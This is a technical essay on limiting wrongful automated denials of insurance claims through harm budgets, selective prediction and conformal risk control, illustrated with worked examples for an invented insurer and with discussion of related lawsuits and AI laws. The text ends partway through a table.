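A deployer can also evade a cap on automated decisions by having a person approve them. Potter reports that Cigna faces a lawsuit over a system that, according to the complaint, let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, set a target in internal documents of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. A cap that counts only what the AI decides alone would miss wrongful denials in both cases, which is another reason to count every decision.

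Sending claims to people also takes time, and a patient may go without treatment while waiting. A budget that leaves out this delay will understate the harm from sending claims to reviewers. Suppose reviewers make no mistakes, but the delay on each claim they handle causes a loss of 0.01. If the insurer sends them 950,000 claims, the delays add up to a loss of 9,500, the same as the loss from the wrongful denials the reviewers prevent. With 400,000 claims, the delays add up to 4,000, so the cap still does more good than harm. More generally, referring a group of claims reduces harm only if the reviewers' error rate plus the average loss from delay is below the AI's error rate on those claims.

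### Who bears the harm

Two deployments can cause the same total harm but distribute it very differently. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans. Most people would object more to the second policy, but a sum doesn't distinguish between them. A count of claims also doesn't show whether the same person was harmed repeatedly. The insurer's 500 wrongful denials could fall on 500 people once each or on 50 chronically ill patients ten times each.

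Heidari, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy (2021), whose work Beckers and colleagues describe, study how people judge policies with uncertain outcomes. They represent a policy by each person's probability of harm, p₁ to pₙ. The expected total harm is the sum of these probabilities, so it is the same whether one person is certain to be harmed or each of n people has a 1/n chance. They replace this sum with w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ), where w is a function that increases small probabilities and reduces large ones. They found that the policies often adopted in practice seem to be those with the lowest weighted sum.

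However, using the weighted sum to set budgets could favour concentrating harm on a few people. Suppose the weighting function w turns a probability of 0.0005 into 0.005 and 0.5 into 0.45. If an insurer spreads 500 expected wrongful denials evenly over a million claimants, the weighted sum is 5,000. If it concentrates them on 1,000 claimants who each have a 50% chance of wrongful denial, the sum is only 450. An insurer that minimised this sum would choose the second policy. The weights may describe how people react to risk, but that doesn't make them a fair way to distribute it.

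Beckers and colleagues propose adding up the harms and then adding a penalty, α, if any group on a predefined list suffers disproportionately, meaning that its average harm exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen amount, β. Suppose kidney patients file 20,000 of the insurer's million claims and suffer 300 of its 500 wrongful denials. Their average is 0.015 per claim, against 0.0005 overall, so the penalty applies if β is 0.001. But the penalty would be the same size if they suffered 400, so once it applies, it gives the insurer no further reason to protect them.

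A separate budget for each group avoids this. The kidney patients would have a budget of 10, in proportion to their claims. But it would be hard for the insurer to check that it was staying within that budget. A random calibration set of 20,000 claims would contain only about 400 from kidney patients, and at the permitted rate the insurer should expect 0.2 wrongful denials among them. Finding none would therefore be very weak evidence that the budget was being met. The insurer would need to label many more of these patients' claims, or send most of them to people. Separate budgets also protect only the groups that somebody thought to list.

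### Many small harms in law

In the United States, people with similar complaints can sue together in a class action, which makes it worthwhile to pursue harms too small for separate lawsuits. The best-known case about automated denials is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in 2023. It concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital. According to Potter, the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed the resulting denials and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, so commentators are mistaken when they call 90% the error rate.

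The remaining claims in the case concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*), rather than how many denials were wrong. The plaintiffs' theory of damages also does not require them to identify each wrongful denial. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the unlawful use of nH Predict caused all members of the class to overpay for their insurance. This theory treats a large harm to some patients as a small financial harm to every class member, which is easier to prove for a whole class but gives little information about who went without care.

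A class action can fail if the plaintiffs cannot reliably identify the victims. In March 2026, a judge in the same federal court refused to let patients sue another UnitedHealth company as a class over coverage of HIV prevention, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026). Their expert had tried to infer from claims data who had received the treatment, and the judge found the method unreliable. That case did not involve AI, but the same difficulty could arise if an audit showed that an AI had wrongly denied about 500 claims but not which ones.

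Laws on the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, count harm differently. Under California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve one of these:

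- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. It bars private individuals from suing under it and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois adopted a law modelled on both in July 2026.

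Suppose the insurer's wrongful denials led to 60 deaths in a year. That is more than 50, but each death would follow from a separate decision. Even if one faulty update caused them all and a court treated it as a single incident, wrongly denying a claim is not on the list. The duties also fall on companies that train very large models, not on an insurer that uses one. CalMatters (2025) reported a similar complaint from critics of SB 53, that the law does not cover government systems that score people and can lead to refused services or accusations of fraud.

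This gap matters because ordinary systems do much of the recorded harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) studied incidents from a public database and concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. Many incidents involved systems built for a single purpose. The database relies on journalists, so it probably under-represents less spectacular harms, and some harms never occur as distinct incidents.

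Other laws regulate how an organisation makes each decision. California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Such a rule may prevent some mistakes, but if managers approve the software's recommendations too readily, an employer could still wrongly dismiss many people.

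## Selective prediction: deciding which cases to leave to people

Once an insurer has set a harm budget, it has to decide which claims its AI may handle alone. Computer scientists call this problem *selective prediction*. The program answers the cases it is likely to get right and declines the others, which usually go to a person.

### The reject option

The idea dates from the 1950s, when C. K. Chow studied machines for reading characters. A machine with a *reject option* can leave a character unidentified if it can't read it reliably. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for rejecting cases and described how the error rate and the rejection rate are related.

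In Chow's model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes it, if an error costs 1 and a review costs d, the cheapest policy is to refer a case whenever the probability of an error is above d. If the insurer values the harm of a wrongful denial at $5,000 and pays $20 for a review, d is 20/5,000, or 0.004, and the insurer should refer every claim with more than a 0.4% chance of wrongful denial.

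This rule doesn't limit the total number of wrongful denials. If 900,000 claims each had a 0.3% chance of wrongful denial, the insurer would automate them all and wrongly deny about 2,700. It could assign a higher cost to wrongful denials until the total fell to 500, but then it would be choosing the cost to fit a budget. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) adds that meaningful costs are often hard to choose, and gives the example of an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

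El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, did without costs and studied the trade-off itself. They compared the automated share, which they called coverage, with the *selective risk*, the average loss among the cases that the program decides alone:

selective risk = E[L × ψ] / E[ψ]

L is again the loss that the AI's decision would cause, and ψ is 1 if the AI decides alone and 0 otherwise. Each threshold gives one automated share and one selective risk, and plotting these pairs produces the *risk–coverage curve*. When the AI decides every case, the selective risk is its ordinary error rate. If the risk score is informative, the selective risk falls as the AI decides fewer cases.

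El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked whether a program could decide some cases with no errors at all. They assumed that one rule in a known set labels every case correctly. The program keeps all the rules that fit its training examples and answers only when those rules give the same label, so it can't be wrong. If the set of rules is finite, the share of cases it declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. But with infinitely many rules, some distributions of cases force it to decline everything. They concluded that a very low error rate may require the program to decline a very large share of cases. An insurer that can tolerate only one error in 2,000 claims may therefore have to leave many claims to people.

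### The 2017 threshold search

Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the idea to deep neural networks. Their method takes a trained network, a score that ranks its answers, a permitted selective risk and a set of labelled cases. In the terms used here, it works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration cases by risk score and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the cases at or below the threshold, n, and the errors among them, k.
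3. Calculate an upper limit, b, on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below the permitted risk, try a higher threshold. Otherwise try a lower one. Each round halves the range still to search, so 20,000 cases take 15 rounds.

The limit b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would be very unlikely. With 15 rounds, it is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/15, summing over j from 0 to k,

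where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. The method divides δ by the number of rounds because every round is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample. Suppose the insurer sets δ to 5% and finds 10 wrongful denials among 10,000 claims below the threshold. The observed rate is 0.1%, but b is about 0.22%.

If the calibration cases are drawn independently from the same source as the new ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk at every threshold tried is no higher than the limit calculated for that threshold. The guarantee applies to the limit the method reports, which can be far above the permitted risk if the score ranks cases badly.

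In the 2017 paper's best-known result, Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated a network called ResNet-50 on about 25,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs. They set the permitted selective risk at 2% and δ at 0.1%, and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. The network answered 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. Cutting the permitted risk to 1% reduced the share answered to 38%. When only the best guess counted, the network answered 26% of the images with a 2% limit. Those networks and their error rates are now of historical interest. An insurer that automated 59% of a million claims with a selective risk of 2% could expect nearly 12,000 harmful errors.

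### From selective risk to a total

That last figure comes from multiplying three numbers:

expected automated errors = number of cases × automated share × selective risk

A low selective risk therefore doesn't determine the total number of errors. At 0.1%, the insurer wrongly denies 300 claims if the AI decides 300,000, and 900 if it decides 900,000. A better risk score can even increase the harm from automation, because if the insurer holds the selective risk at 0.1%, it can automate more claims, and the AI's errors rise in proportion.

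The insurer could set the permitted selective risk at 0.05%. The automated share can't exceed 1, so the expected total can't exceed 500. But this is stricter than necessary, because an AI that decided half the claims would have an expected total of at most 250. Conformal risk control, the subject of the next section, instead limits the product of the automated share and the selective risk.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this product the *generalized risk*. It equals the error rate per decision, E[L × ψ], defined earlier. Researchers often compare scoring methods by averaging the selective risk over all thresholds, which gives too much weight to a program's most confident errors. When Traub and colleagues averaged the generalized risk instead, the ranking of methods changed substantially on five of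 six datasets. The generalized risk converts directly into an expected total, so a deployer with a harm budget should ask vendors for it.

### The minimum number of referrals

Even a perfect risk score leaves some work for people. Let μ be the AI's error rate if it decided every case, α the permitted selective risk and p the automated share. Automated errors make up at most αp of all cases. Referred cases make up 1 − p, and at worst the AI would have got every one of them wrong. So

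μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With μ at 0.01 and α at 0.0005, the insurer must refer at least 0.95% of claims, or about 9,500. A simple count gives the same answer. The AI would make 10,000 errors, the budget allows 500, and each referral prevents at most one.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used the formula to check whether a target is realistic before calibration. One large model had an average loss of 0.24 when it picked out names in text. To bring this down to 0.10 among the answers it gave, it had to decline at least 15.6% of the texts. A smaller model, with an average loss of 0.42, had to decline at least 35.6%. These minimums hold whatever score is used to choose which texts to decline, so only a more accurate model can lower them.

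### Why real scores need many more referrals

The minimum is reachable only if every error has a higher risk score than every correct decision. In practice the two overlap. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the shortfall to five sources:

- cases whose right answer the available information doesn't settle;
- a model too simple for the task;
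- scores that put cases in the wrong order;
- chance variation in a finite sample;
- practical faults, including imperfect training and changes in the data.

A common remedy is to recalibrate the scores so that, for example, a score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of error. Rabanser and Papernot found that this seldom helps much, because it changes the scores but rarely the order of the cases. If the insurer relabels every score of 0.10 as 0.02 and adjusts its threshold to match, the same claims still go to people. Improving that order requires new information, such as features of the case that the old score ignored.

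*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) uses a classical theorem from statistics to show that the best score, in theory, is a likelihood ratio. For each file, this ratio compares how common similar files are among the AI's correct decisions and among its errors. Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh approximate it by measuring whether a new file is closer to past correct decisions or past errors. The insurer would have few errors to learn from, since 20,000 labelled claims contain only about 200.

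The usual measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct decision. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows roughly how many claims the insurer must refer to keep the AI's expected errors at 500. It assumes that the scores of errors and of correct decisions follow two bell curves of equal width. The last column also assumes that reviewers wrongly deny 2% of the claims they receive.

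| AUROC | Claims referred | Claims automated | Reviewers' wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 950,000 | 50,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.7 | 820,000 | 180,000 | 16,400 |
| 0.8 | 680,000 | 320,000 | 13,600 |
| 0.9 | 440,000 | 560,000 | 8,800 |
| 0.973 | 150,000 | 850,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 60,000 | 940,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 990,500 | 190 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.9, the insurer must refer more than 40 times the minimum number of cases to catch 95% of the errors. Correct decisions outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so a threshold low enough to catch that many errors also refers a large number of correct decisions.

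### How well language models rank their own errors

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 language models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average across models was highest on applied and professional subjects (0.750) and lowest on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Individual models can vary much more by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science.

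More accurate models aren't always better at giving their errors lower confidence than their correct answers. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Claude Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 partly by stating less confidence in the errors it still made, but two later versions became more accurate without getting noticeably better at separating errors from correct answers. Google's Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of an older Gemma model's confident errors, yet its average confidence in its own new errors was 91 out of 100. A model that makes fewer errors has fewer cases that need to be referred to people, but its remaining errors may be just as hard to find.

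Results on medical tests are similarly mixed. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5's figure is uncertain because the model made at most eight errors, and GPT-5.5 made none, so its AUROC is undefined. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reported an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.71 for a model that reads images of bowel tissue.

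Comparing repeated answers often works better than other simple scores. Kotte tested six scores on small and medium-sized open models, and agreement between repeated runs was the best on seven of eight datasets, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.82. Combining scores added only 0.004 on average. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined seven inexpensive signals and reached 0.833 on 100 questions. The model answered 62 of the 100 correctly, including 47 of the 50 with the highest combined confidence. It answered only 6 of the next 25 correctly, compared with 9 of the bottom 25, so the ranking was of little use below the top half. The study built and tested the score on the same 100 labels, so these results may overstate how well it works.

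Poorly calibrated confidence is a smaller problem than poor ranking. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that several open models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, although the probabilities were inaccurate. A threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so an insurer can still use them, but it has to measure the ranking on its own claims and with its own way of asking the model how confident it is. Cacioli tested 20 models and found no correlation between how well a model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones and how well its choices to keep or withdraw each answer did.

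### When the reviewers make mistakes

Standard guarantees for selective prediction count no harm from a referred case. Geifman and El-Yaniv's selective risk leaves such cases out altogether, and Bai and Jin's ψ gives them a loss of zero. For a real claimant the total is

number of cases × [automated share × selective risk + (1 − automated share) × reviewers' error rate].

Suppose the insurer refers 150,000 claims to reviewers, who wrongly deny 2% of them. The reviewers would add 3,000 wrongful denials, six times the budget, to the AI's 500. The insurer could truthfully report that its AI met the limit, even though it had wrongly denied 3,500 claims in total.

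Referring fewer claims would reduce the total number of errors here. The total is lowest when the insurer refers a claim only if the AI's chance of wrongly denying it is above 2%, the reviewers' error rate. This is Chow's rule with that rate as the penalty for a referral. With the same risk score, the insurer would refer about 61,000 claims. The AI would then make about 1,360 errors and the reviewers about 1,220, or about 2,580 in all. No threshold can produce a lower total with these reviewers and this score, and it is still five times the budget.

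These figures assume a fixed error rate for reviewers, but it may depend on what the insurer shows them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs for cases where the AI is uncertain, one that hides its prediction from the reviewer and one that shows the prediction with a warning flag. Hiding it assumes that people judge uncertain cases better unaided, which Sargeant and colleagues consider often unwarranted. But people tend to accept a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, and the AI is most likely to be wrong on referred claims. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on grounds of UK discrimination law and leave open whether it improves decisions. The insurer could try both designs on its calibration claims.

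### Review capacity

Reviewers are also limited in number. If each claim takes 15 minutes to review and a reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, 150,000 referrals would take 25 reviewers a year. With an AUROC of 0.9 and 440,000 referrals, the insurer would need 73 reviewers.

An insurer with only 20 reviewers can handle 120,000 referrals a year. If it raises the threshold so that the AI refers only that many claims, the AI's expected errors increase from 500 to about 670. If it keeps the threshold, 30,000 claims are still waiting at the end of the year. It could tell reviewers to work faster, but if that doubled their error rate to 4%, they would wrongly deny another 3,000 people. A budget and a staffing level can be incompatible, so the insurer should check this before it deploys the AI.

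The average also hides busy periods. Twenty-five reviewers can decide about 600 claims a day, so in a week with 900 referrals a day, about 1,500 claims are left over by Friday. If a manager raises the threshold to clear the backlog, the AI will decide riskier claims than those it already handles.

The invented insurer has a simpler way to save reviewers' time. Only a denial can be a harmful error, so the insurer can let the AI pay claims on its own and send only proposed denials to people. If the AI proposes to deny one claim in ten, people review 100,000 claims. The AI then causes no wrongful denials, but reviewers who err 2% of the time would still wrongly deny 2,000 people. The insurer doesn't need a risk score, though it will pay some invalid claims. This method doesn't work where either answer can injure someone, as when a program decides whether a patient has cancer.

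### Unequal effects on different groups

Sending uncertain cases to people can reduce errors overall while doing little for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Each dataset had a misleading pattern that a model could learn, such as an association between chest tubes and fluid around the lungs. A model that relies on tubes will miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients who are still untreated.

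On a language task, Jones and colleagues let the model decline half of all cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the worst-served group's error rate went from one and a half times the other group's to five times. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the model declined more cases. The model was confidently wrong about these people, so requiring more confidence removed its correct answers about them faster than its errors.

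Groups can also differ in how often a program refers their cases to a person. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied programs that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. When the programs declined to make 20% of predictions, the rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%, but the rates by school year ranged from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. Sargeant and colleagues point out that in lending, people from groups with little credit history are likely to get uncertain predictions more often, so they wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. They argue that applying the same referral threshold to everyone, regardless of group, can therefore amount to unlawful discrimination in the UK.

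A separate threshold for each group can even out referral rates, but it won't help much if the score ranks errors badly within a group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) adjusts an existing model to meet limits on both disparities and referrals, using only unlabelled cases. In the paper's experiments, a moderate referral rate removed the usual conflict between fairness and accuracy. Jones and colleagues instead trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any referrals. Declining uncertain cases then improved accuracy in all the groups, but training required knowing each example's group.

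## Conformal risk control: setting the threshold from a harm budget

*Conformal risk control* (CRC) is a method for choosing the threshold so that the expected loss per case received, and therefore the expected total, stays within a chosen limit. It works with any AI and any risk score, although if the score is poor, people will have to decide most cases.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) builds on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers for each case, such as a shortlist of diagnoses, and limits the probability that the set omits the right answer. Conformal risk control applies the same kind of limit to any loss with a known maximum.

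### The algorithm

Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises. For the insurer, λ is the threshold with its sign reversed, so a higher λ means a lower threshold and more claims for people to decide. Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i at that setting, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the permitted expected loss per case. The deployer then does the following:

1. Run the AI on the n calibration cases and work out the loss on each one at every setting.
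2. For each setting, add up the n losses, add B, and divide by n + 1.
3. Choose the least cautious setting at which the result is at most α.

In symbols, the chosen setting λ̂ is the smallest λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands in for the new case. Nobody knows its loss yet, so the formula uses the worst possible value.

The guarantee is that E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α, where case n + 1 is the new one and the average runs over both the calibration set and the new case. It holds for a calibration set of any size, under four conditions:

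- The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable.
- No loss exceeds B.
- The loss on a case never rises as the system becomes more cautious.
- At the most cautious setting, no case has a loss above α. The insurer meets this condition because it can send every claim to reviewers who make no mistakes.

Conformal risk control also places a technical condition on jumps in the loss, which the insurer can satisfy by automating only claims that score strictly below a cut-off.

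The deployer must also choose the AI and the risk score before looking at the calibration set. In an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone calibrates two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration data, which breaks the guarantee even if the data are exchangeable. An insurer makes the same mistake if it tries ten risk scores on its 20,000 claims and keeps the one that automates the most claims, because part of that score's advantage is probably luck.

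### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the deployer also knew the new case's loss. It could then find λ′, the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The proof compares λ′ with the setting that CRC chooses.

1. CRC's setting is at least as cautious as λ′. The formula uses B for the new case, and the real loss can't be larger. So wherever the formula gives at most α, the true average over the n + 1 cases is also at most α.
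2. Loss never rises with caution, so Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(λ′).
3. The ideal setting depends on the n + 1 cases as a group, and not on which of them is new. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average loss, which is at most α.

Combining the steps gives E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(λ′)] ≤ α.

The method keeps the expected loss close to the permitted level, α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the cases are independent, losses are never negative, and losses are not prone to jump at any particular setting. With B = 1, 20,000 calibration cases and a million new cases, the expected total would be at most 100 below the budget.

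### The insurer's threshold

Bai and Jin apply this idea to the choice between automation and review. Their framework, SCoRE (Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values), has a simple rule for limiting the marginal deployment risk, E[L × ψ]. Automate a new case if

(1 + sum of the calibration losses at or below its risk score) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 is the largest possible loss. Bai and Jin show that this rule automates exactly the cases that CRC would.

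The insurer's α is 0.0005, and n + 1 is 20,001, so their product is 10.0005. Subtracting the maximum loss of 1 leaves 9.0005, which is the most that losses on calibration claims with risk scores at or below the threshold can total. If every wrongful denial has a loss of 1, the limit is nine wrongful denials. The AI makes about 200 on the calibration claims. The insurer sorts these by risk score and sets its threshold just below the tenth-lowest score.

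In this case, a new claim does harm only if it is one of the ten lowest-scoring wrongful denials among all 20,001 claims. Each of the 20,001 is equally likely to be the new claim, so the probability that it is one of those ten is 10/20,001, just under 0.0005.

If the insurer permitted ten errors in 20,000 claims, the same rate as 500 in a million, the threshold would lie just below the eleventh error and the expected total would be 550. The insurer would have chosen the threshold to fit the calibration errors, so the expected error rate on new claims would be slightly higher. Adding 1 to the sum corrects for this.

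The method works the same way with graded losses. With the losses used earlier, the claims below the threshold could include nine wrongly refused cancer drugs, or 450 wrongly refused blood tests at 0.02 each.

Across a million claims, this rule keeps the total deployment risk, αm, at or below 500 whatever risk score the insurer uses. The score affects only how many claims the insurer can automate, from about 50,000 with a score no better than chance to about 560,000 with a score that has an AUROC of 0.9.

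The insurer may care more about saving staff time than about the number of claims it automates. Bai and Jin let the deployer assign a reward to automating each case, and prove that with a large calibration set the best ranking is by expected loss divided by expected reward. Suppose one claim has a 0.1% chance of wrongful denial and would take a reviewer five minutes, while another has a 0.2% chance and would take an hour. The second claim is riskier, but automating it saves six times as much time per expected error, so it should have the lower score. Dividing by the reward made a visible difference in some of Bai and Jin's simulations but little difference in their real datasets, probably because it rarely changed the order of those cases much.

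### Experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested CRC on photographs of the gut. A model called PraNet marks the pixels it predicts belong to a polyp, and the loss is the fraction of the polyp's pixels it misses. A more cautious setting marks more pixels, so the loss cannot rise. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 0.1, tested on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the images. The loss averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114.

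In a second experiment, the model had to list every type of object in a photograph. With 4,000 calibration images and 1,000 test images, the average fraction of types missed was 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The averages in both experiments are just below the limit, as the theory predicts, but many individual divisions of the data into calibration and test sets must have exceeded it.

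Bai and Jin's clinical experiment used intensive care records. It considered a hospital that wants to plan with a model's predictions of how long patients will stay, but only where the predictions are accurate. The loss was the squared prediction error, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Of 10,000 records, they used 5,000 to train the model, 3,000 to train a second model that predicted its errors, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Over 100 runs, the average loss per patient stayed close to the chosen limit, and the hospital could still use many of the predictions.

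Bai and Jin had much less data for their language model experiment. A model wrote reports on chest X-rays, and the loss was a weighted count of the findings on which its report and an expert's disagreed. The risk score came from 12 measures of the model's uncertainty. They used 100 reports to tune those measures, 200 to train the score, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing. The rule again kept the average loss within the limit and still released a useful number of reports.

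Neither experiment closely resembles the insurer's problem. With 100 calibration reports, the rule can't release anything at a limit below 1/101, or about 1%, but the insurer's limit is 0.05%. The next section covers how much data such a small limit requires.

Chen and Li also used CRC in the experiments on mathematics problems described earlier. On Omni-MATH, a difficult set, the larger of their two models submitted wrong answers to 30.3% of the problems before calibration. They set a limit of 6.5% and calibrated on 300 problems. The rule permitted 18 wrong answers among these, which guaranteed an average rate of at most 19/301, or 6.31%. On 300 new problems, the model submitted wrong answers to 5.8%. When they repeated the split between calibration and test problems 2,000 times, the rate averaged 6.31%. But correct submissions also fell, from 29.3% to 16.7%.

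Across all models and settings, eight of the 36 tests exceeded the limit. A guarantee about an average allows individual results to exceed the limit, and a deployer will see only one result.

### One calibration set governs the whole year

The insurer calibrates once and then applies the threshold to a million claims. If the ten lowest-scoring errors in its calibration set happen to have unusually high scores, the threshold will be too high for every claim that year. The 500 is an average over the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn, so the result from any one set can be higher or lower.

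The size of this effect can be calculated exactly if claims come independently from one unchanging source and no two have the same score. For any threshold t, let G(t) be the fraction of all claims that the AI would wrongly deny with a score of at most t, which is the true rate of harmful errors per claim at that threshold. The values of G at the scores of the wrongful denials in the calibration set are distributed like the smallest of 20,000 numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The insurer's threshold is the tenth-lowest score among these denials, so its true error rate has the same distribution as the tenth-smallest of the 20,000 numbers, which is Beta(10, 19,991).

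Its mean is 10/20,001, or 0.0005, and its standard deviation is about 0.000158. Over a million claims, the expected total is 500, with a standard deviation of 158. The number of errors also varies by chance once the threshold is fixed, which adds 500 to the variance and brings the standard deviation to about 160. The earlier beta-binomial formula gives the same result with a correlation between errors of 1/20,002. So even if the AI's errors have no cause in common, their shared threshold makes the standard deviation of the total about seven times what it would be if the errors were independent.

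The total will exceed 500 in about 46% of cases, 750 in about 7% and 1,000 in about 0.5%. A total above 750 requires a true error rate above about 0.00075. At that rate, the 20,000 claims in the calibration set would contain 15 errors on average. The threshold can be this high only if they contained nine or fewer, which has a probability of about 7%.

The relative spread is roughly 1/√10, or 32%, because the position of the tenth error determines the threshold. The other 19,990 calibration claims barely affect it. Deciding more claims doesn't reduce the spread, because they all use the same threshold.

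The same calculation explains most of the gap in Chen and Li's experiment described earlier, where a limit of 6.5% produced 7.1% wrong answers. With 500 problems for calibration and 500 for testing, one model's rate of wrong answers has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so an excess of 0.6 points could easily arise by chance.

In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the Beta result for independent cases and warn that exchangeability alone is not enough to predict how well a particular calibration set will perform. The distribution of total errors in a future batch needs only a weaker assumption. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, shows that it is exactly beta-binomial, assuming only that the calibration cases and the whole batch are exchangeable together. The proof adds the new cases one at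 a time and uses the fact that each is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

A deployer can use this distribution to check its software. The insurer could repeatedly split its 20,000 claims in half, calibrate on one half, count the errors in the other, and compare the counts with the predicted distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends a similar test and notes that a poor match probably means a mistake in the implementation.

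### Bounding the average loss with high probability

An insurer that can't accept a 46% chance of exceeding its budget can instead use *risk-controlling prediction sets* or *Learn Then Test*, which keep the average loss below α with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) note in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that CRC can be less conservative than risk-controlling prediction sets because it limits only the expected loss.

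Both methods calculate how unlikely the calibration results would be if the true average loss were above the limit. If the insurer's true rate at some threshold were exactly 0.0005, the calibration set would contain ten automated errors on average. The probability of seeing four or fewer would be 2.9%, and of seeing five or fewer, 6.7%. The insurer can therefore permit only four errors if it wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.0005. It sets its threshold just below the fifth-lowest instead of the tenth, and its expected total falls from 500 to 250.

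The table compares the two rules with the uncorrected choice of ten errors. The last column assumes an AUROC of 0.9.

| Calibration errors permitted | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 500 | Chance of more than 750 | Claims automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (uncorrected) | 550 | 167 | 58% | 12% | 580,000 |
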